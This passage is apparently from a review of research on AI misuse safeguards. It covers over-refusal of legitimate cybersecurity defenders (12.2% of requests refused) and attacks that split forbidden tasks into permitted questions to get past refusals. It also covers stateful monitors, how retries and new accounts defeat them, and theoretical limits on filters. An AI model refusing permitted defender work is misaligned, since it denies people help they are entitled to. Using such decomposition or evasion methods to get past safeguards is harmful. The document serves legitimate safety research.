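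The best evidence on over-refusal of defenders comes from real requests, though the models are from 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for strengthening systems against attack. The models refused students more often when they said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). Attackers often claim permission too, so the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse. If so, checking users before the conversation, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, helps defenders more than letting them explain themselves in a prompt.

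### Whether the tests agree on where the line lies

At the extremes, the test designers broadly agree that models should explain general concepts and refuse open requests for actionable help with serious harm. But when Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, and three refused only about 1% of the time.

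There is much less agreement about borderline work. One RefusalBench task is to design a protein that binds to a toxin, and models get credit for refusing. BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues, includes a similar task among its routine ones because researchers design such proteins to develop antivenom. A model that helps with it counts as suitably permissive.

The cybersecurity tests differ from company policies and from one another. Saebo and colleagues think all safe models should refuse to write exploits, but Anthropic and OpenAI allow it for some verified users. Jones and colleagues would forbid all attacks on power grids, whereas Anthropic lets approved teams test them with permission. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues propose ignoring the user's stated purpose and judging a request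 by how much of an attack it completes, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it requires, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models to take a stated harmful aim into account.

Experts can disagree even when they use the same written scale. In CyberDualEval, two experts gave a proof of concept the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons, and agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82.4%. They had detailed guidelines and averaged more than five years' experience. BioTIER reports no comparable figure for biology, and its requirement for consensus may have excluded the prompts on which experts would have disagreed most.

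## Experiments with harmful tasks split into permitted questions

BioTIER scored each answer separately. To measure what someone could assemble from several permitted answers, researchers have to split a forbidden question into parts, collect the answers to the parts, and score the combined result. They have also begun testing monitors meant to detect users who split questions this way.

### How requests stay below a threshold

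A request can stay within the rules because it asks for less detail than they forbid, leaves out the purpose, or covers only one part of the task. Less detail may be enough for someone with experience, just as an experienced baker needs only the outline of a recipe.

Rules that depend on a request's purpose fail when the user leaves the purpose out, as when someone asks for the volume of a sphere without mentioning that the sphere is a bomb. Someone who splits a harmful task into permitted questions has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. In the experiments, a weak language model does this in place of a person with little expertise.

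### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong, because otherwise an attacker could get the answer by asking one model directly. Existing tests weren't suitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing.

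The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful, and then filtered the results.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Strong models that are willing to answer all agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refuse the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

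The paper's appendix gives a count of 7,500 candidate questions over three rounds instead of 4,800. By either count, about 1% or fewer were kept. The 50 final questions are all about biology, and the researchers made another 15 about cybersecurity.

In the main experiment, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into smaller ones, sent them to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an option. The baseline for uplift was Qwen2.5-7B's own score without help, which was close to random guessing.

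| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct when split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 refused almost every question in its original form but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of them. Because each model left more than half of the smaller questions unanswered, the weak model had to work with an incomplete set of answers. Judging each request alone provided some protection, but much less than one would expect from the refusals of the original questions.

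Splitting had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, where the best jailbreak reached only 18.7%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, some jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting. Those two models answered most of the questions when asked directly, so no attack could improve the results much. On the original WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing, splitting made the answers less accurate. The gain on GPT-5 therefore came from avoiding refusals, not from working through a problem in steps.

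### How much uplift the scores represent

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what an attacker gains. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored far below the 25% that someone could expect from guessing among four options. Suppose the attacker really knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest:

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.506

This gives *k* ≈ 0.34, or about a third of the questions. When the weak model split the questions and answered the parts itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. The test had only 50 questions, so each one is worth two points.

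The answer key is also uncertain, because the correct option is the one that several strong models agreed on, including GPT-4.1, which had written the questions. If those models shared a mistake, another model could earn a point by repeating it. But across ten models, BSD scores closely matched general ability on biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. A mostly wrong key would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

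Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier than a real project would be. The weak model could see the options when it decided what to ask, whereas someone trying to carry out a procedure has to think of the possibilities as well as choose between them. Picking the right option mostly requires knowing or working out a fact, so a score of 50% on such a test doesn't mean that half of a protocol is complete.

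The baseline made a large difference when Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5's answers | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | None |

Llama scored low on its own partly because it refused some questions. An attacker using Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers added 12 points. Uplift was smaller in cybersecurity than in biology, partly because the strong models refused fewer cybersecurity questions.

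OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all the closed models in these tests, and open-weight models have improved too, so the figures don't describe current systems. The experiment is still evidence that refusal rates can mislead. GPT-5 was the strictest model on direct questions, but a much weaker model could use it to answer many of them.

### Looking for a pattern in one user's questions

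Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect the splitting. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that judged each prompt alone, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

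The stateful version selects the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 prompts from one account and has a model read them together. This raised the AUC on split questions to 0.79 with the small Llama model and 0.86 with a larger one.

Even so, most of the detector's flags were wrong when harmful prompts were rare. With 1 harmful prompt in 100, and the detector set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for judging prompts one at a time. A provider could reasonably use such a detector to choose accounts for a person to review, but if it blocked every flagged user, most of them would be innocent.

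Brown and colleagues acknowledge that users can evade the detector by switching accounts, but point out that switching takes effort and may itself look unusual.

### Monitors that see a conversation or everyone's requests

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) present TurnGate in *One Turn Too Late*. This monitor follows one conversation and reads each answer before the user receives it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *TwinGate* that the provider can't tell who sent any request, so their monitor compares requests from all users.

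| Monitor | History it sees | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | One conversation, including the answer about to be sent | 82.3% | 16.6% of harmless conversations |
| TwinGate | Stored requests from all users, without identities | 76–77% | Under 0.2% of harmless requests |

The false-alarm rates aren't directly comparable, because one conversation contains several requests. Shen and colleagues also chose harmless conversations that used the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones, so TurnGate would probably interrupt ordinary users less often than it did in the test.

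TurnGate comes close to applying a specificity threshold to a whole conversation. It is designed to block the first answer that, combined with earlier answers, would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. The researchers trained it on simulated conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity in which another model had marked that answer. In the test, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of harmful conversations at exactly the marked answer and 40.9% too early, and it missed 17.7%.

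Reading the answers matters because the same questions can get very different amounts of detail. If a model explains why yeast needs warmth but never gives a temperature, the user may never collect a full recipe. A monitor that reads only the questions can't detect the difference. One such monitor, based on GPT-5.2, missed 41.2% of harmful conversations and interrupted 35.2% of harmless ones. Llama Guard interrupted almost nobody but missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations. OpenAI's safe completions could therefore help against incremental extraction, even though their graders score one answer at a time, as long as the model's general answers don't add up to a protocol.

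TurnGate did worse against simulated attackers who could try again after a block. They succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and nearly 68% with five. A version of TurnGate trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. The tests used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

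There is less evidence for biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a monitor caught all 120 harmful plans split across an agent's separate steps, but the researchers built those plans to exercise the monitor's detection methods. They describe the experiment as a check that the methods work, not a measure of how well the monitor would resist attacks in general.

TwinGate turns each request into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored requests. Its designers trained it to give similar numbers to requests that serve the same harmful aim, even if they share few words. It blocks a request whose numbers are too close to those of an earlier one. A separate comparison recognises near-copies of earlier requests and repeats the previous decision, so that a harmless question isn't blocked just because many people ask it.

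TwinGate normally lets through the first question of a new harmful task because it has nothing to match the question against. On average, the attacker received about 1.65 answers before the first block. The 76–77% detection rate includes every task in which TwinGate blocked at least one question, even though the attacker might already have enough information or might find the missing answer elsewhere.

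Even at a low false-alarm rate of 0.2%, TwinGate would mistakenly block up to 2,000 in a million harmless requests. If the same traffic contained 100 harmful aims, it would catch about 77. A rival monitor that checked a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

TwinGate's memory is limited too. One graphics processor could store about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. Larger databases can hold more, and the monitor can merge similar entries. TwinGate's performance held up when it could store only a quarter of the test traffic, but fell sharply at a tenth. To connect questions asked a week apart, a busy provider would need far more storage and would have to keep some data from every user's requests for the whole week.

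Within those limits, TwinGate cut the success rate of a simulated attacker deliberately trying to evade it from about 99% with no defence to 9%. An attacker who knew the monitor's full design succeeded 18% of the time. These results depend on the pieces of a split task leaving some recognisable trace in the traffic, and Sun and colleagues later proved limits on what a monitor can do when there is no such trace.

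Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, also monitor activity across accounts, but to detect cyberattacks by agents. Their monitor groups similar activity and adds up weak signs of misuse. A language model examines a group's records together only when the group looks suspicious enough. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors, with little extra delay for about 99% of traffic. This advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. In a two-month exercise in which testers tried to defeat it, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack across accounts.

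### When a monitor should step in

A monitor can catch a harmful task but flag it before the agent has taken any harmful step. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated agent transcripts, allowing each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. Most monitors caught 78–96% of the split tasks, but their first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14–50% of cases. Nearly all the other flags came before that step.

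An early flag still stops a harmful task, but the provider may have little evidence to justify it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that they were often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened at all. Monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions also reacted to requests it was about to refuse. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. One language model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated their tools, so real transcripts could give different results.

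It was also hard to identify where the harm began. Language models labeled that point in the transcripts, and when different models labeled the same 40 transcripts, their labels fell on the same message only 67.5% of the time. Scores for both this benchmark and TurnGate depend on such labels, so some of the "early" blocks may reflect disagreement about where the harm began rather than a mistake by the monitor.

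*TRACE* (2026) includes a guide for scoring conversations, with a threshold that takes earlier turns into account. A conversation scores at least 3, where 5 means overtly harmful, if its turns together reveal a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest, even if the current question has a harmless answer. The score rises to 4 if a natural, helpful answer to that question would contain materially harmful content.

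This rule covers the bread collector, but two careful readers could disagree about when a pattern becomes "apparent", just as they could about "detailed". The rule also depends on signs of intent, while TurnGate is designed to measure how much information the user has received. Someone whose questions look like food-science coursework could therefore collect the whole recipe before any harmful direction became apparent.

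## Theoretical limits on a written threshold

A developer could settle more cases by replacing words such as "detailed" and "apparent" with exact cutoffs. These cutoffs would still draw a sharp line on a continuous scale, and they would not limit what several answers reveal together.

### Exact rules and vague ones

Suppose a developer could score every answer from 0 to 100 by how much of a bread recipe it supplies, and wanted its model to stop at 50. An exact rule would allow some answers and block others that are nearly the same, as a ban on giving temperatures in degrees does. Anyone who wanted the recipe would also know from the rule how much they could ask for.

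A vague rule, such as "not too detailed", hides the cutoff but also makes it unstable. If different judges put the cutoff anywhere between 40 and 60, with equal probability, they would refuse an answer scoring 45 a quarter of the time, although the developer means to allow it, and would allow an answer scoring 55 equally often. If every request got a fresh, independent judgment, someone who asked for the 55-point answer five times would have a 76% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). Real classifiers are more consistent, so asking again would help less, but a vague rule still favours people who persist.

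Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, while "do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Legislators fix a speed limit in advance, whereas a court decides what was unreasonable after somebody has driven. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them afterwards. Because people can work out more easily what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it.

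On this account, a ban on giving temperatures is a rule, and OpenAI's internal test of whether an answer materially lowers the barrier to harm is a standard. Kaplow's economic argument applies well here, because a developer writes a rule once and its models apply it to an enormous number of requests, so small savings in interpretation add up. Kaplow's concern about rules that cover too much or too little also applies, since a ban on temperatures would block advice on where to store flour and would miss the instruction "bake until the crust is dark brown".

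The comparison with courts is weaker in other respects. A court considers past events and can hear evidence about them, while a model has to decide before anyone has used its answer and can't take the answer back. Developers therefore give a standard much of its content in advance, when they grade training examples. Users read a standard, but the trained model applies something closer to an unwritten rule. Courts also publish their reasons, which makes a standard more predictable over time. AI developers publish few verdicts on borderline answers, so users mostly learn where the limit lies by trying requests.

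A speed limit also works because driving just below it serves the law's purpose, but a user can defeat the developer's purpose by asking for ten different answers that each score 49, just below a threshold of 50.

A safeguard could try to avoid a sharp cutoff by rewriting riskier requests into safer ones. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a safeguard can't simultaneously leave safe requests unchanged, treat similar requests similarly and make every result safe. If it leaves safe requests unchanged no matter how close they are to the threshold, and treats similar requests similarly, it must also leave unchanged the request exactly on the threshold.

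Letting one borderline request through does little harm by itself. To prove that clearly unsafe requests also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that risk rises steeply enough beyond the threshold. Their theorem doesn't cover safeguards that refuse requests or filter answers. A classifier that switches abruptly from answering to refusing falls outside the theorem for the same reason an exact rule does, because it treats two nearly identical requests differently.

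### What undecidability shows about filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about what a text means. They start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

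For example, a program might test whole numbers one after another for some rare property and print a bread recipe if it finds a number that has it. A filter that blocks exactly the programs that print recipes would have to determine whether such a number exists. Running the program might not settle the question, because it could search forever without finding one.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can identify every harmful program a language model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem behind this conclusion doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and models read and write texts of limited length. They still consider it relevant because antivirus developers have great difficulty predicting what a hostile program will do.

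The theorem rules out a filter that judges every program correctly, but it allows one that errs only on the side of caution. Such a filter could block every program it was unable to verify, including the number search, and never let a harmful one through. This would result in over-refusal. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter would encounter a program that is hard to judge. And it concerns the behaviour of programs, whereas an answer about chemistry or biology is usually a short text that a filter can search for quantities and temperatures.

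Another argument in the 2023 paper does cover texts of limited length. A user who shares a private code with the model could receive text that looks harmless but encodes something forbidden. Because any text could be the coded form of some other text, a filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the code would have to permit everything or nothing. The argument holds only if the model can apply any code accurately. The researchers also concede that the strict result no longer holds if the filter considers the user's input as well as the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

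Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based a similar argument on cryptography. They proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. The model can do that much computation and the filter can't. This gap is realistic, because developers want filters to use far less computation than the models they protect. But the researchers constructed the models for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behavior may be contrived.

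Ball and colleagues proved a limit on filters that read answers, and it holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. The limit matters only where the harm in an answer is hard to judge, since a filter for obvious harm, such as a recipe with temperatures in it, is easy to build. The proof covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't extend to the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers, which reads the model's internal activity.

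These results all concern content that someone has hidden. The bread collector hides only the purpose of the questions.

### Why permitted pieces can make a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues make a simpler argument about combining pieces. A forbidden text consists of smaller expressions and a structure that combines them. A useful model must be able to produce the expressions, and a filter that checks each one in a separate conversation can't detect the structure. The researchers point out that Isaac Asimov described this loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, using an example in which several robots each perform a seemingly innocent step and together poison someone.

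*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a deliberately minimal example with three capabilities. Neither A nor B alone gives access to the forbidden C, but both together do. A check that approves A and B separately has therefore approved everything needed for C. Security specialists have studied similar combinations for decades. The pattern is also common in ordinary work. Of 900 records of software agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once.

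The argument shows that permitted outputs can always be combined into a forbidden one, but not how much work they save. Glukhov and colleagues themselves give the extreme example of a model that will print any letter of the alphabet, and so has in a sense released every forbidden text. Only someone who already knew the text could put the letters in order, so the model has given them no new information.

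The 2023 paper also describes a system that could withstand this kind of combination. The provider would allow only a fixed list of inputs and outputs and check every combination of them in advance. The model would then be little more than a very large lookup table, and there might be too many combinations to check.

### Measuring what several answers leak

To say how much a set of answers helps, one needs a measure that covers all of them together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call theirs impermissible information leakage:

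leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after ÷ *p*_before)

Here *p*_before is someone's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before they use the model, and *p*_after is their confidence afterwards. The logarithm measures the proportional gain, so it treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as equal to a rise from 10% to 90%, even though someone who is 0.9% confident still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by *p*_after corrects this by giving the smaller rise less weight.

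The researchers tried the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, all of which Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. A small model had to answer each question with help from a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama Guard screened the requests and replies. The small model typically asked six narrower questions. For comparison, the small model also used PAIR, an automated jailbreak.

| Small model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt, biology | Flags per attempt, chemistry |
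|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Narrower questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Narrower questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Narrower questions extracted more information than the jailbreak in every comparison and triggered fewer flags. The difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.317), while the other three were statistically significant. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested. In Brown and colleagues' later benchmark, splitting questions also beat jailbreaks on the models that refused most.

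### A limit on the total

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how a provider could guarantee a limit on leakage, using an approach from privacy research. Organisations that published data about people used to assume that removing names was enough, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details. Privacy specialists responded with methods that limit how much a whole series of answers can reveal about one person.

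Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most *ε*, even in the worst case the provider considers. For *k* answers, the limit is:

total leakage ≤ *k* × *ε* + dependence between the answers

The last term measures what the answers reveal about one another beyond their shared connection to the forbidden fact. It is zero if each answer follows directly from that fact. It could be positive if, for example, a model had several good bread recipes to draw on and took all its answers from the same one. The oven temperature might then reveal which recipe it was using and make the answer about flour more informative.

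A specificity threshold can reduce *ε* by making each answer more general. It can't reduce *k*, the number of answers someone collects.

To keep *ε* low, the researchers propose a method called randomised response, which they adapted from surveys on sensitive subjects. The service returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty reply the rest of the time:

*t* = *ε* ÷ (the largest expected leakage from one answer), up to a maximum of 1

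### A lock with ten settings

A hypothetical lock has ten switches, each either on or off, and only one of the 1,024 combinations opens it. A model refuses to give the combination but will say whether any one switch should be on. Each reply gives one bit of information, halving the number of possible combinations, so ten replies, one for each switch, reveal the full combination.

A provider that wants to leak at most one bit over ten questions must set *ε* at 0.1. The dependence term is zero, because every reply follows from the combination. One reply can leak a full bit, so *t* is 0.1 ÷ 1, and the service may answer only one question in ten. The guarantee covers only those ten questions, and someone who could keep asking would learn the whole combination after about 100 questions on average.

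The danger grows differently under the 2024 measure. The table uses base-2 logarithms and starts from someone who knows none of the settings.

| Settings known | Combinations left | Confidence in the right one | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

After five replies, the person has half the combination, but the score is still close to zero. A safeguard that waited for a high score would act late, although the early replies contain as much information as the late ones. How much a reply helps depends on what the person already knows. For someone who already knows nine settings, the missing one raises confidence from 50% to 100%, which scores 1. For a beginner, the same reply scores 0.002. A provider that considered only beginners might multiply 0.002 by ten and expect a total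 of 0.02, when the real total is 10. Providers therefore have to plan for people who need only one more piece, and treat everyone else's questions just as cautiously.

Honest users pay for that caution. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if empty replies are worthless, people keep exactly a share *t* of the value they would otherwise get wherever randomised response applies. A locksmith with a good reason to ask would get one reply in ten. The researchers also derived a more general limit for any safeguard that holds leakage per answer to *ε*:

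information an honest user gains ≤ *ε* + *H* + *P*

*H* is what the honest user would still not know after learning the forbidden answer. *P* is the information that makes a wrongdoer more confident in conclusions the provider permits. The limit is the smallest value of this sum across the forbidden questions and wrongdoers the provider considers. Someone who asks what colour the lock is can still get a full answer, because the combination reveals nothing about the colour and *H* is large. The locksmith wants the combination itself, so *H* is zero, and anything beyond *ε* has to come from *P*. The formula describes the dual-use problem quite well, because a safeguard can tell honest users little when they want the same facts as wrongdoers.

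The lock is much simpler than real technical knowledge. The replies are always true and equally informative, and flipping a switch takes no skill. Researchers can read a model's confidence directly in a multiple-choice test, but a service can't measure a stranger's confidence. The framework is therefore more useful for explaining how leakage accumulates than for setting a limit in a product. Randomised response would also work poorly in a product, because a virologist who got an empty reply to nine questions in ten would go elsewhere.

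### When the provider can't tell who is asking

The limit on total leakage assumes that a provider can count one person's questions. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues examined what happens when the provider can't do this because a person sends requests under identities it can't link and combines the answers elsewhere.

Suppose three accounts ask about flour, yeast and oven temperatures. The accounts may belong to three people with separate interests or to one person collecting a recipe. The requests, accounts and times are identical in both cases, so any monitor makes the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, someone ends up with a recipe only in the second case. More memory or a better language model wouldn't help. Sun and colleagues proved that nothing the service computes from this record, including the model's draft answers and internal activity, can distinguish the two cases.

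The researchers then calculated what protection would cost, using an idealised defender. This defender sees the complete history of requests and recognises exactly which piece each one seeks, but doesn't know who will combine the answers. Honest users also ask for the same pieces, and their requests are the matched requests in what follows. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the matched ones, the lowest success rate the defender can achieve is:

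attack success = 1 − *B* ÷ *D*, or zero if *B* is larger than *D*

*B* is the number of matched requests the provider is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. If *D* is 100 and the provider accepts 25 mistaken blocks, attackers succeed 75% of the time.

*D* depends on the pieces that honest people request least. A provider can stop a task by withholding a single necessary piece, so it can choose the one that the fewest honest people ask for. If no honest person needs that piece, blocking it does not affect honest users. Protection requires refusing many honest requests only when every necessary piece is in ordinary demand, as all the parts of a bread recipe would be.

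The defender does much better if honest users return under familiar accounts while the attacker uses a new one, because the defender can then block the first request for a piece from any unfamiliar account. In a simulation, this stopped all single-attempt attacks and blocked about 0.8% of matched requests. When honest users also arrived under new accounts, the same protection required blocking 17.5% of matched requests.

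Retries remove this advantage. An attacker who gets a refusal knows that the attempt failed and can make another. The provider learns nothing from the refusal, because it never finds out whether it turned away an attacker or an honest newcomer. Suppose a task has *n* pieces and each attempt at a piece gets through with probability *r*. The chance of collecting them all with up to *R* attempts at each is:

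(1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ)ⁿ

If the attacker needs three pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 50% chance of success, the attacker gets all three 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% of the time with five. With more attempts, the success rate approaches 100% unless *r* is zero for at least one piece. To make *r* zero, the provider has to refuse that piece every time, including to honest users who need it if it can't distinguish them from attackers. In the favourable simulation with familiar accounts, attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

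### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these results on 91 artificial programming tasks related to cybersecurity. Two commercial models refused every task when asked for the whole. A smaller model with its refusals removed couldn't complete the tasks alone, but could with separate answers from the protected service. The tasks had 365 pieces in total. The researchers generated 11,393 matched requests in harmless contexts and ran the code to confirm that each one provided the same piece. They also included ordinary chat traffic.

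The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defence. A defence had to block no more than 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On families of tasks the defences had not seen, every policy within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% by the second.

| Policy, on unfamiliar tasks with one attempt | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked |
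|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| A classifier that judges each request alone | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| A monitor that summarises related requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact recognition of pieces, with a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact recognition of pieces, with one record for all users | 0% | 25.5% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows show that the difficulty is knowing who combines the answers. Perfect recognition of the pieces was useless when each account had its own record, because the attacker used a new account each time. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked a quarter of the honest requests for the same pieces. Only a policy with information about who combined the answers avoided both problems, and no real service has that information.

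An adapted version of TwinGate blocked nothing at any setting that met both caps, although the original had caught about three-quarters of harmful tasks in its designers' own test. This is probably because the new test contained many honest requests for the same pieces, and a monitor that looks for similar aims can't distinguish them from harmful requests.

### How far the result extends

The 99% figure applies only to tasks that Sun and colleagues chose because the tasks could be split. Of the 491 tasks they screened, 262 met all the conditions. The others failed because some of the code, or the assembled result, didn't work. Splitting therefore often fails, even in programming, where a computer can check each piece immediately. The study doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

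The number of matched requests also matters. When there were only as many of them as attack requests, one monitor limited attackers to a 40% success rate on the first attempt, though this rose to 84% within five. A highly specialised step in biology may have few honest requesters, which would make it easier to protect than the pieces in this test. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common such requests are, and the researchers caution that their test traffic doesn't represent a real service's. Several of the monitors relied on a small, two-billion-parameter language model. A stronger model might recognise pieces better, but that still wouldn't reveal who combines them.

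In this study, an attack fails if any piece is missing. That assumption suits a program that won't run without all its parts, but it overstates the protection in the case of the lock, where a person who lacks one setting has only two combinations to try. For a real project, much depends on whether someone can guess the missing piece or find it elsewhere.

The 1% cap is also a choice, and it protects a small group. If matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, as in one of the simulations, the policy with exact recognition and a single record would stop every attack while blocking only about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way understates the defence's burden, because people with an honest need for those pieces would still be refused about a quarter of the time. A provider might reasonably accept those refusals to prevent a catastrophe,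 particularly if the people affected could apply for verified access. It would still have to recognise the pieces, which the real monitors in the test did imperfectly.

The proofs also assume that an attacker can easily create new identities and try repeatedly, and the researchers' suggested remedies mostly aim to make this harder. Payment requirements and rate limits make it harder to start again. Reputation systems give people a reason to keep one account. A provider could identify which requests belong together by using reliable links between accounts, or credentials that confirm something about users without revealing their names. All of these measures exclude some honest people or reduce their privacy, and a determined attacker may find ways around them.

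A provider can also control what happens to an answer. Sun and colleagues mention narrow permissions, restricted tools, isolated environments for running code, and controlled release of results. A service could confirm the owner's identity and open the lock for them without revealing how the switches are set.

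## Trials of how much detail helps novices

Knowing all ten settings is enough to open the hypothetical lock, but carrying out a laboratory protocol also takes skill. A policy that keeps a model from giving written steps protects people best if those steps are what a novice lacks. People who doubt that language models make biological weapons much easier to produce often point to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If they are right, a protocol helps a novice less than its detail suggests, and help with failed attempts may matter more.

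### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it measures how well a model helps troubleshoot practical problems in laboratory virology, and this kind of help is at the top of the scale of detail. Each question lists several statements, and the model must pick all the true ones. Even four statements allow 16 combinations, so guessing rarely works.

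Virologists who could use any resource except language models and colleagues averaged 22.2% on the VCT, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year. More recent progress looks less dramatic. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship was highly capable across SecureBio's biology benchmarks, but that changes from earlier models were mixed.

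A high VCT score shows that a model can diagnose a failure that an expert has described. A novice would have to notice what went wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then act on a good one.

### Novices working at a computer

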